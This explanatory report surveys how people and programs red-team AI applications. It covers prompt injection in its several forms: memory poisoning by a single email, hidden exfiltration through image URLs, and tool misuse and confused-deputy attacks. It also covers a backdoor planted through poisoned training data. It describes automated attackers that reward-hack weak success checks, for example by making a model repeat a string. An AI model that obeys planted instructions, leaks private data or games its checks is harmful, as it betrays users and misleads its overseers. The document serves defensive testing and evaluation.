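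The memory attack appears to be MemGhost, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues developed with a mixture of human and automated work (*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, 2026). The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. The email must make an agent save a false memory without mentioning it to the user, and the memory must affect what the agent does later. Zhang and colleagues chose this goal because earlier tests were mostly for immediate hijacking. They also assumed that users read an agent's replies but seldom inspect its memory.

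They then built a stand-in agent for a language model to practise on. They scored each email on whether the agent saved the false memory and whether its reply gave the attack away, and trained the model to write emails that scored well. With one email per case, the trained model succeeded in 87.5 percent of 56 new cases against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 71.4 percent against an agent built with Anthropic's software and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The trained model did better than all seven existing methods it was compared with, some hand-crafted and some automated.

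This is good evidence that models are learning to write attacks, even without feedback from the real target. But the program was told which false memory to plant each time, and people designed the scoring. The experiment didn't test whether a model could come up with the goal or judge which false memories would do the most damage.

Katie Paxton-Fear seems to have created the backdoor. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) reports that she altered an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to execute remote code. The attack took ten malicious training examples and cost less than $100. Training a model is always partly automated, but the summary credits a person with the attack and doesn't establish who or what wrote the examples. The low cost fits Microsoft's lesson about simple attacks.

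The research on connectors, most likely PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, involved no attack. The company, which sells monitoring, followed 2,517 connectors for six weeks and found that 931 had changed. Slack's went from 14 tools to 32, and 21 read-only connectors gained the ability to create, edit or delete data. A tester's knowledge of the setting can therefore go out of date within weeks. PromptArmor doesn't explain how it tracked the changes, but software is clearly better suited than people to tracking thousands of connectors.

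Interpreting a change may take more thought. One connector's new instructions told the agent to send feedback whenever a tool gave poor results. PromptArmor recognised that this feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with, even though the request looks like routine quality control. PromptArmor doesn't say in its report whether a person or a model spotted the risk.

The four cases can't show how people compare with programs at finding flaws, because researchers rarely publish searches that find nothing. If 400 people and two programs had searched, and people had found all four flaws unaided, only one person in a hundred would have succeeded, and the two programs' failures would be almost no evidence about programs in general. Credit is also misleading, because a report would name the researcher even if a model had read the code. A fair comparison would give people and programs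 the same product and the same amount of time, and would publish the failures of both.

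## The case for dividing the work, and for limiting the application

Microsoft used both people and software to test the same products, and the large AI developers do too. Many practitioners therefore care more about how to divide the work between people and software than about which is better. Others doubt that any tester can show that an application is safe, and would rather build it so that a successful attack can't do much damage.

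### People find an attack and machines repeat it

The division of labour works as a cycle. A person finds a new kind of attack, a program produces variations and runs each one many times, and people investigate whatever the program flags. What they learn may suggest another kind of attack.

PyRIT, the open-source framework that Microsoft's red team wrote, suits the middle of this cycle. A tester chooses a target and supplies prompts. Components called converters rewrite the prompts, for example by translating or encoding them, and PyRIT sends the results to the target. Others, called scorers, grade the replies, and a database keeps every exchange so that someone can examine or rerun it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT helped them find serious vulnerabilities faster and cover more of the possible risks, but they describe it as a supplement to human judgement and creativity.

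Someone also has to decide which variations are worth running. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Larger models can often decode it, so an attacker may be able to hide instructions in it. A smaller model may be unable to decode it, in which case testing that model with base64 attacks is probably a waste of time.

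At the invented shop, a cycle could start with the assistant's odd remark about keeping replies short, which revealed that email can change its notes. A tester sketches an attack in which a planted note takes effect when a clerk next opens the case. A program writes the note in 20 wordings and five languages and aims each version at four tools. That makes 400 variations, or 12,000 runs at 30 tries each. If the program flags 1 percent of the runs, a person has 120 transcripts to read, which takes four hours at two minutes each. Nobody sees the other 11,880, so the flagging rule limits what people can discover. Reading a random hundred of the unflagged transcripts would be an easy precaution. The attacks that people confirm join the shop's static test set, and the program replays them after every update.

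### How Anthropic and Google combine the two

According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google both replay a fixed set of attacks from a public competition on indirect prompt injection. Participants in the competition found the attacks, which the companies' software repeats.

Neither company relies on replay alone. Damianakis and Psounis quote a warning from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Anthropic also tests its models against adaptive attackers. An earlier Anthropic system card lists those tests alongside red-teaming by outsiders and a live bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they report.

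Opus 5.5 also shows why someone has to look beyond the attacks already in the test set. Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Damianakis and Psounis cite a related example from the card. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A program that only replayed attacks through tool results would have recorded an improvement and missed the problem with pasted text.

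Google has automated more of the search for new attacks. Damianakis and Psounis, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), describe an automated attacker that is rewarded for finding new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings. Google also commissions independent external testing. Google says in its public overview, *Responsibility & Safety*, that constant automated attacks have significantly improved Gemini's protection against indirect injection, but the overview is promotional and gives no figures.

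Rewarding novelty addresses a known weakness of automated attackers, which tend to repeat whatever has already worked. OpenAI's GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. This habit can also harm the defence. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which researchers added machine-written attacks to a model's defensive training. The attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. In Google's tests, an automated attacker broke more scenarios when confined to one technique than when it could choose freely. These results suggest that automated attackers benefit from being told to try a different approach, though another program could give that instruction.

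The main objection to this division is that it may only describe the tools of a particular year. In Microsoft's account, which covers operations up to October 2024, testers wrote the injections for one attack chain by hand. By 2026, Zhang and colleagues had trained a model to write injections without feedback from the real target, and Google was rewarding its attacker for the kind of novelty that the division leaves to people. Supporters can answer that people should do whatever machines can't do yet, but that is true of any division of labour and gives a company little help in planning its tests.

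A company could check this division of work against its own records by noting, for every confirmed finding, whether a person or a program first came up with that kind of attack. If the human share fell towards zero over several model updates, even though people had a fair amount of time to search, keeping them in that part of the work would be hard to justify.

### Whether testing can ever be enough

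The last of Bullwinkel and colleagues' eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Testers can't try every attack, and an attacker needs only one that they missed.

Damianakis and Psounis describe a growing view that prompt injection can be contained but will probably never be eliminated. They cite OWASP, OpenAI, the programmer and writer Simon Willison, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's 2026 paper *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. One reason is that models receive instructions and data in a single stream.

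Many applications are also supposed to act on what they read. A customer of the shop emails, "Please send the parcel to my office instead," and the shop wants the assistant to change the address. If a stranger sends the same sentence about the same order, it is an attack. Telling the two emails apart depends on who sent them and whose order it is. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would have to determine which instructions to follow.

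Recent models make injection look less inevitable. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 in a browser succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted, called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". By the rule of thumb for failed attempts, zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true rate as high as about 2.3 percent, and this estimate applies only to scenarios like the ones tested. That may be good enough for an assistant that summarises reviews, but it is less reassuring for one that can open every customer's profile and send email to anyone.

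### Removing one of three ingredients

In a 2025 post called *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison advises against letting an agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three could leak data, because an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data out.

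The shop's assistant has all three: `get_profile` reads private data, `read_email` and `read_reviews` bring in text from strangers, and `send_message` reaches any address. Removing any one of them breaks the path. The developers could restrict `send_message` to the customer's address on file, or withhold `get_profile` whenever the assistant has read a stranger's email in the same session. They would also have to look for less obvious ways for data to leave. For example, if the assistant can display an image from any website, an attacker can have it put a customer's address into the image's URL, which sends the address to the attacker's server when the image loads.

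This approach doesn't require anyone to predict the wording of an attack, and a tester can check for the combination by reading the tool list. But it addresses only data theft. A planted instruction to call `change_address` could send a parcel to a thief without revealing anything private, so tools that move money or goods need separate limits.

### Separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al.) describes CaMeL, a design that lets an application keep all three abilities but controls how information moves between them. It uses two language models. The first receives the user's request, which is treated as trusted, and writes a short program that lists the tool calls needed. It never receives the emails or web pages that those calls return. The second extracts whatever the program needs from the untrusted text, but can't call any tools. Ordinary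 software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks a set of policies before every tool call.

Suppose a clerk at the shop asks the assistant to tell a customer the status of the order mentioned in her latest email. The first model might write this plan:

1. Open the customer's latest email.
2. Have the second model extract an order number from it.
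3. Look up that order.
4. Send the order's status to the customer's address on file.

If the email contains an instruction to send every customer's profile to an outsider, the second model may well be fooled, but it can only return an order number, and no step in the plan opens other profiles. The email can't add such a step, because the first model wrote the plan before anyone opened the email.

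The attacker can still influence the order number. If the second model returns the number of a neighbour's order, the plan will look up that order and try to send its status to the wrong person. The shop's third business rule is that an order's details may go only to the customer who placed it, but the software can block the message only if someone has written that rule as a policy.

False text can also get through. When a shopper asks for a summary of the reviews, the second model may still repeat a false claim that the kettle was recalled, because writing a summary follows the plan. Some useful requests also don't fit the design easily. A clerk who says "do whatever this customer is asking for" wants the email to determine the plan, which CaMeL is built to prevent.

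Damianakis and Psounis note that designs such as CaMeL resist injected text by construction, so rewriting the injection can't test them. A tester would have to look for errors in the software that runs the plan, or for policies that are missing or too loose.

### Replaying attacks against three defences

Three other systems restrict what an agent can do after it has read something malicious. Progent limits which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. DRIFT works out from the user's request which calls to expect, checks any departure from them, and removes conflicting instructions from the agent's context. ROPE (Routed Origin Policy Enforcement), as its name indicates, applies rules according to where information came from.

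Damianakis and Psounis tested all three defences with injections that had already worked against an undefended agent running on an open model, Qwen3.6-35B. Their program, AutoPI, had succeeded in 670 scenarios in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks in banking, travel and office software. They took one successful injection per scenario and ran it once more, unchanged, with each defence in place. In the 351 scenarios that all three defences supported, the injection worked again in about 27 (7.7 percent) with Progent, 9 (2.6 percent) with DRIFT and 29 (8.3 percent) with ROPE.

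With the defences in place, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. An assistant that used to handle 80 out of 100 requests would handle between 48 and 62. A shop might accept that drop for refunds and outgoing email but not for questions about opening hours, which is a reason to put the strictest limits on the tools that can do the most harm.

The success rates are only a lower bound on what AutoPI could achieve against these defences. It wrote the injections to fool an undefended agent, and in the replay it got only one try. An attacker who adapts can start with the same injection and try something else if it fails. For instance, if Progent blocks messages to outsiders, the attacker can ask for a harmful change to a call that Progent permits. Such an attacker should break at least as many scenarios as the replay did, and possibly far more.

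All three defences had previously held AutoDojo, an automated attacker that does adapt, to success rates below 10 percent. But AutoDojo was the least successful of the four adaptive programs that Damianakis and Psounis compared on the undefended model, so a stronger one might do better against them.

Damianakis and Psounis themselves put more weight on training the model to resist attacks. They argue that a leading model with such training is already harder to attack than the add-on defences in the research literature, and they note that the companies that build these models add classifiers, policy checks and user confirmations on top. Training and policy checks can fail in different ways, because a new wording may defeat the training and a missing policy lets a harmful call through however well the model interprets its input.

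### What is left to attack

Where the design blocks injected text, an attacker has to use actions the application permits. The customer who claims a $15 voucher and then returns the order has injected no text. Because both requests come from the user, CaMeL would treat them as trusted and carry them out unless a policy linked the two.

If the shop puts its permissions into code, part of the remaining testing becomes much easier to automate. A program can call each of the eight tools directly as each of the three kinds of user, once for the user's own order and once for somebody else's, which makes at most 48 calls. Code that applies fixed rules gives the same answer every time, so the program doesn't need to repeat each call 150 times, as it would with a language model.

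Those calls can only show whether the code enforces the written permissions. To catch the voucher trick, the shop would need a policy that checks for an earlier voucher before paying a refund, and whoever writes that policy has to know the voucher was meant only for customers who keep their orders.

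## Whether a machine can tell that an attack succeeded

A program could ask the shop's assistant for a voucher and then a refund in a thousand different wordings. If its success check doesn't cover that combination, it will record every conversation as ordinary, including any in which the attack worked. This suggests that, in general, testers can automate an attack only as far as a machine can check whether it succeeded.

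In an automated test, the success check counts the successful attacks and, if the attacker is adaptive, determines which attempts the attacker builds on. Errors in the check therefore misstate the risk, and they can also ruin an adaptive attacker's whole search, because the attacking program will produce more of whatever the check rewards.

### Checks that read the system's state

The most reliable checks look at what the agent changed rather than what the model wrote. In the benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024), each test pairs a user's task, such as adding an event to a calendar, with an attacker's goal, such as stealing the user's credit card details. After the agent finishes, a program checks the simulated mailboxes, calendars and bank accounts against formal criteria to determine which of the two it achieved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives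 examples of such checks, such as whether an email was sent or money was transferred, and notes that they avoid the unreliability of judge models.

A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the agent may have resisted the planted instruction or may have tried to obey it and been unable to finish. An incompetent agent can therefore look secure. To check for this, AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal directly, as if the user had asked for it. Damianakis and Psounis ran each such request 50 times and used the share of requests that the agent completed at least once as a rough ceiling on the attack success rate.

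State checks also don't show why something happened. If a customer asks for a refund and a planted email asks for the same refund, the payment records look identical whichever one the assistant obeyed. AgentDojo largely avoids the problem by keeping the attacker's goal separate from the user's task. The automated tester ASPIRE can't rely on that separation, because it writes both the user's request and the planted text, and a carelessly written request could cause the harm without any injection.

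*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for confirming a vulnerability. Rule-based checks must find that the agent called the relevant tool with the right arguments and that the expected effect occurred. The record of the run must also connect the planted text to that effect. A judge model helps interpret ambiguous replies and long runs, and diagnoses where failed attempts stalled, but it can't confirm a vulnerability if the rule-based checks fail. A mistaken judge can therefore misdirect the search, but it can't confirm an attack that was meant to trigger a payment if no payment took place. The design reduces the need for judgement but doesn't remove it, because connecting the planted text to the effect still takes some interpretation.

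### Planted secrets

Some attacks leave every record unchanged, such as when an assistant tells a stranger a neighbour's address. Testers can detect such leaks by planting a unique marker in the private data and having a program search for it in replies and outgoing messages. Wallace and colleagues used a version of this method to train GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. In some tasks, the target's instructions contained a PIN that it must never reveal, and code scored the result.

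A long random marker almost never appears by accident, but a short one can. The PIN 4815, for example, also occurs inside order number 148152. Missed leaks are harder to prevent than false alarms, because a secret can leak without appearing in any reply. GPT-Red learned to find a PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any four-digit PIN, since they can distinguish 2¹⁴ (16,384) possibilities. None of the answers has to contain the PIN, so a program that searches only for the four digits can miss the leak.

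### Judge models

State checks and planted secrets cannot show whether a reply misleads the user. This mattered in the public competition whose attacks Anthropic and Google replay, because attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and also hide it from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's two checks. A program compared the agent's tool calls with the harmful action. A judge model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, which always included concealment, and every score had to exceed 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, 7 used only the program and 2 used only the judge model.

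The judge model had a large effect on the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and the judge passed about 53 percent of those, giving the published success rate of 8.5 percent of all attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, the judge passed only about 24 percent of the attempts in which the agent carried out the harmful action. A different threshold could therefore have changed the published rates considerably. Dziemian and colleagues based the threshold of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on their own data.

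Damianakis and Psounis used one open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the target, judge, attacker and tool simulator when they attacked these scenarios with AutoPI. This keeps costs down and makes the experiment easy to repeat, but the judge may miss the same things as the target. A judge model is also vulnerable to prompt injection, so an instruction in the evidence may influence its grade.

*The Attacker Moves Second* notes that models that grade harmful content are vulnerable to adversarial inputs and to attackers that learn to maximise the score. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring.

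### How attackers exploit a weak check

One of their own attacking programs had done that. They were training it against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, and scored each attempt by how likely the target was to produce a chosen phrase. The program could write both the phrase and the text around it. It soon began repeating a string many times, which made the target likely to continue the repetition. The scores were high, but they showed only that language models tend to repeat themselves, which the researchers already knew.

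Checks written in code can fail in the same way. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target's instructions prohibited emojis, symbols and pictograms, and a program graded the replies. The attacker asked in Chinese for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such edge cases.

A check is firm if the attacker can't satisfy it without doing the harm, whether or not the check is code. Looking for a second refund in the shop's payment records is a firm check, because the only simple way to make one appear there is to get the shop to pay it. Code that searches replies for the words "refund approved" is not firm, because an attacker could satisfy it by asking the assistant to translate the phrase.

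An attacking program can also do real harm by means that no outsider would have. Suppose it gets the shop's assistant to issue a refund by posting a review ten times longer than the public form accepts, or by editing a staff record. The refund is real, but the test has found nothing that a customer could exploit. GPT-Red is allowed to alter only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and some tasks also limit the length or format of the attack. Programs and judge models reject any attack outside those limits, and it earns a reward of zero.

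OpenAI added two more filters for tasks in which the attacker tries to obtain harmful content. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation or similar change, since the attacker would learn nothing new. The other rejects conversations that don't look like something a user might write. After a qualitative review, Wallace and colleagues judged their checks on invalid attacks highly effective. If a filter is a model, an attacker could in principle learn to get past it too, so someone still has to read a sample of the attacks that earn rewards.

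### When real successes are rare

Even a judge model that no one is trying to mislead can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the shop runs 10,000 tests and 50 attacks really succeed. The judge catches 95 percent of the successes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the failures. It flags about 47 real successes and 199 failures (2 percent of 9,950), so only about one flag in five is real. The share depends heavily on how many attacks succeed:

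| Real successes in 10,000 tests | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 50 | about 47 | 199 | 19% |
| 5 | about 5 | about 200 | 2% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows. But its flags become less reliable as the application improves, because there are fewer real successes to find and almost as many failures to misread. For example, when OpenAI replayed the competition's human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, which a person inspected and found to be a grading mistake.

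False alarms also distort the reported attack success rate. In the middle row, the true rate is 0.5 percent of attempts, but the judge would report about 2.5 percent. If the developers then fixed most of the problems and the true rate fell to 0.1 percent, the reported rate would fall only to about 2.1 percent. The owner might conclude that the fixes had hardly helped.

The problem is worse for a program that attacks each scenario repeatedly and stops at the first reported success. If the judge wrongly flags each failure with an independent probability of 2 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 150 attempts is about 95 percent. The program would report success in nearly every scenario even if every attack had failed. Real errors aren't independent, since a judge tends to misread the same kinds of reply, but an adaptive attacker may cause more false alarms by producing more of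 those replies.

A second judge with the same accuracy would reduce the 199 false alarms to 4 and keep 45 of the real successes, if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. But two language models will probably misjudge many of the same replies, so a program that reads the payment records is a better second check wherever those records show whether the attack succeeded.

These figures also show that even an unreliable judge can be very useful. At two minutes each, a person would need more than eight working weeks to read all 10,000 transcripts, but only about eight hours to read the 246 that the judge flagged. They would miss two or three of the 50 successes. So a weak check does not make automation pointless. The claim that automation reaches only as far as the machine's check still holds for tests that run without anyone reading the results, and for adaptive attackers, which use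 the check thousands of times before a person sees anything.

### Real findings that do no harm

A successful attack may not matter. A tester might get the shop's assistant to print its own instructions, which contain only what customers can already read on the website. A program might report that support clerks can open any customer's profile, which is what the shop intended. A person has to recognise such cases and rank the rest, and this work grows with the number of findings.

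The best figures on that workload come from ordinary software. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which its partners use its models to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and publishes the totals. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any triage. Outside security firms then review some of the candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the counts for May, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives those for November:

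| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |

Between those dates the firms reviewed 4,476 candidates, but Claude produced 14,947 new ones, so the number of unreviewed candidates grew by half. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

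Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives the harshest assessment. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public ledger, which lists 7,349 of the findings, with 217 marked as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. In the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic's total grew by 11,813 findings, and the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

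KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, accepts part of this criticism but argues that some of it misreads Anthropic's figures. For instance, setting 217 fixes against 37,966 candidates compares finished repairs with suspected flaws, most of which no outside reviewer has checked. The public figures also leave out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and repaired in their own products. The ledger may also be out of date, since Garrity found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked as fixed. But by Poireault's count, maintainers had received 4,866 other findings that the ledger did not mark as fixed. These can't all be dismissed as unreviewed guesses, and somebody has to deal with each one.

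### Who does the checking

Anthropic has started to pass some of the checking to the software's maintainers. It launched a scanner that lets them request findings and triage the results themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were low-severity vulnerabilities, and 9 still awaited a decision.

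This figure and the confirmation rate of 94.2 percent measure different things. Anthropic counts a bug as a true positive if its outside reviewers confirm it, even if the maintainers later decide not to fix it because it falls outside the project's threat model or affects code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic also warns that reviewers sometimes make mistakes, and it calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slower, measure of impact. Stenberg judged whether each bug was a security problem for curl. Programmers have also searched curl for flaws for decades, so there are probably fewer left to find, and false alarms make up a larger share of the reports, as in the bottom row of the judge's table.

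Companies that pay outsiders for vulnerability reports can require the sender to prove that the attack works. Anthropic's bug bounty rules allow it to close false or merely theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI, and they require a working demonstration with every submission. This makes the check firmer, because the recipient can run the demonstration instead of weighing an argument. The same rule would suit automated tests of AI applications. For example, a program that reports obtaining a forbidden refund could submit the exact inputs and the resulting payment record. The company would still have to decide whether the result is a problem, because a demonstration proves only that it happens.

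### Whether models can rate severity

Language models can already rate the severity of vulnerabilities, and their ratings often match experts' ratings. According to the technology blog WaveSpeed, which cites Anthropic, expert contractors reviewed 198 vulnerability reports by Claude Mythos Preview. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases and came within one level in 98 percent.

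Those figures would be easier to interpret with the distribution of the ratings. If the expert contractors had rated 80 percent of the reports critical, a program that rated every report critical would have agreed with them 80 percent of the time. The agreement would also mean less if the contractors had seen the model's rating before choosing their own.

Other evidence is less favourable. An earlier post by VulnCheck notes that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude rated its findings as more severe than third parties did. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, by the security company Tenable, reports that both the number of issues and their severity rankings changed when Tenable ran Mythos Preview several times with the same prompt. Tenable sells conventional scanning software, so it benefits from this result, but anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. A company that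 has time to fix only the top 20 findings could get a different 20 from another run. Averaging several ratings would reduce the variation but not a consistent tendency to exaggerate.

Having the model try to do the damage may work better. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies with early access to Mythos Preview, found that the model could combine minor flaws into serious attacks, which helped them with triage. A flaw that looks trivial alone deserves a higher severity rating once a program has used it to reach customer data. Part of judging severity then becomes checking whether an attack succeeded, which a program can do from the state of the system.

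All these ratings concern flaws in conventional software, where the damage is usually a crash or access to a server. Each customer who uses the voucher trick costs the shop $15, so the trick's severity depends on how many late orders the shop's customers return and how quickly the trick would spread. A model with access to the delivery and returns records could estimate the number of returns, but the shop's owner would have to decide whether preventing the loss was worth the annoyance of a stricter refund policy.

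## Misuse of the application's tools

For every tool call, a program can record the tool's name, its arguments, the logged-in user and whatever changed afterwards. Checking whether an attack succeeded is therefore often simpler for tool misuse than for other attacks. A tester can also call the tools directly, without the model.

### How a tester probes the tool boundary

The tester starts by listing the tools and the format of their arguments. Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. A program that offers tools this way, called an MCP server, returns each tool's name, a prose description and the arguments it accepts on request. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, notes that the standard doesn't require a login for this, so an outsider can often get the same list.

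The next step is to find out whose permissions each call uses. The shop's `get_profile` might run with the logged-in user's permissions, or it might use one database account that can read every profile. Customers who ask only for their own details would not notice the difference.

Then the tester sends bad arguments, such as a number out of range, a missing field or another customer's order number, and repeats the calls as users with different rights. The tester also follows the arguments through the code to see whether text from the model reaches a database query or a shell command (a command run by the operating system). If `find_order` pastes the order number into its query instead of passing it as a parameter, a customer may be able to get every order in the database through SQL injection.

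A tester can call a tool directly to find out whether it is faulty, and send requests through the model to find out whether someone with only a chat window could exploit the fault. The results can differ because models often clean up a malicious argument before passing it to the tool. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that kept neutralising the punctuation an attack depended on. The attacking program needed about seven rounds to get the text through unchanged, so a tester who stopped after three would have thought the tool was safe.

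However, developers can't rely on this cleaning. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repeat text that had the form of a tool call. In all six agent frameworks they tried, the software around the model executed the repeated text as a real call. They conclude that a tool should treat every argument as untrusted.

### The shop's 120 cases

A tester of the invented shop could use five kinds of bad argument:

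| Kind of argument | Example | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's record | a customer gives `find_order` a neighbour's order number | depends on the user's role |
| Impossible value | `issue_refund` gets a request for $400 on a $40 order | refusal |
| Malformed value | `change_address` gets an address with no street | refusal |
| Hidden code | `find_order` gets part of a database query | the code never runs |
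| Allowed but unsuitable value | a clerk uses `get_profile` to look up a former partner | depends on the reason |

With eight tools and three roles, there are 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 cases. The model's behaviour varies, so the tester might run each case 20 times through the assistant, or 2,400 runs in all. These would take a person 80 hours at two minutes each, and a program less than seven hours at ten seconds each. Even so, if all 20 attempts at a case fail, the tester can rule out only success rates above about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The tester should also make the 120 calls directly, and once each is usually enough if the code applies fixed rules.

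The right outcome is the same for every role in the 72 cases that involve impossible values, malformed values or hidden code. A program can check the payment records for the forbidden refund. To test for hidden code, it can submit a fragment that would create a harmless marker if it ran, then look for the marker. Rejecting all input with suspicious characters would be wrong, because a legitimate name like O'Brien contains an apostrophe, which also has a meaning in database queries.

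Another 24 cases involve someone else's record. A program can judge these once the shop has written down which roles may use which tools on whose records. For example, reviews are public, and clerks may look up any customer. In the remaining 24 cases, the permissions allow the call and the argument is valid, so a program has no simple rule to apply. Programs can therefore judge 96 of the 120 cases, or 80 percent, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the risk those cases represent.

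### Excess permission and the confused deputy

An application has excess permission if it can do more than its job requires. The shop only needs to write to its customers, but `send_message` can reach any address. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that agents on Google's Vertex AI platform had excessive access by default, including permission to list storage areas and read the files in them. A program can list an agent's permissions by reading the platform's settings, but identifying the excessive ones also requires information about what the agent is for. Comparing the permissions granted with those used in a typical month would roughly identify the excess, but would wrongly flag permissions that the agent needs but rarely uses.

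In a "confused deputy" attack, someone who lacks the authority to do something gets an application that has it to act for them, as when the customer got the shop's assistant to redirect someone else's parcel. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail* records a real case in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots. Developers with permission to edit a chatbot's webhooks, which are calls to other services, could make those calls use the platform's own access token. This extended their permissions from a single chatbot to the whole project.

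A program can look for confused deputies by making direct calls as different users, but it has to test the less obvious functions too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) describes a missing permission check in the function that imports chatbot workflows into Dialogflow CX. A user with certain roles could potentially take over a project with a specially made file. A tester who tried only the chat window would have missed this flaw, which scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Google patched it in March 2026.

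### Programs that test single tools

Fuzzing means automatically sending a program many altered inputs and watching for failures. Traditional fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool that opens a forbidden file usually returns a normal answer. Fuzzers for AI applications therefore need other ways to detect a successful attack.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentFuzz, which searches an agent's source code for sensitive operations, such as running code, querying a database or fetching a web address. A language model reads the names of the functions that lead to each operation and writes ordinary requests likely to trigger it. AgentFuzz scores how close each request came, changes the wording or arguments, and tries again for up to five minutes per operation. It reports a flaw only if its test text reaches the operation in a dangerous form.

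AgentFuzz examined 828 of these operations in 20 popular open-source agents and found 34 new flaws, all of them real. LLMSmith, an older program that relies on analysing source code, found 10 of the same flaws and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz used an average of 3.45 hours of processor time per agent and at most about $7 of model use. People still had to set up each agent by hand, and they adapted the test inputs to see whether a real attacker could exploit the flaws. All 34 were exploitable, but 14 needed extra wording to get past the model's restrictions.

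Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 34 of the 35 known flaws, or 97 percent. A manual review of 83 operations that AgentFuzz had passed as safe found the other one, which needed two messages, one to store the harmful text and another to trigger it. If the other operations have flaws at the same rate, AgentFuzz missed about ten in all and found closer to 78 percent. That estimate is weak because it rests on a single case, but it shows how much the published figure depends on which flaws people already know about.

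Three programs from 2026 test MCP servers. VIPER-MCP, by Sun and colleagues, combines code analysis with prompts that it revises until an agent triggers the flaw. ToFu calls the tools directly. A model reads the description of each argument and helps choose from 74 checks, but ordinary code decides whether the tool has failed one. For example, if a tool is described as reading files only within one folder, ToFu checks which files the tool opens. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, which analyses source code and has a model sketch possible attacks. People then test a sample.

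| Program | What it tested | What it reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 20 agents | 34 flaws | none |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 code repositories | 106 flaws, each with a working exploit | none on 130 servers that experts considered clean |
| ToFu | 273 servers | 508 suspected flaws | 103 of the 508 |
| SCAN-MCP | 10,121 servers | 27,123 suspected flaws | 25 of 130 single-tool reports checked by hand |

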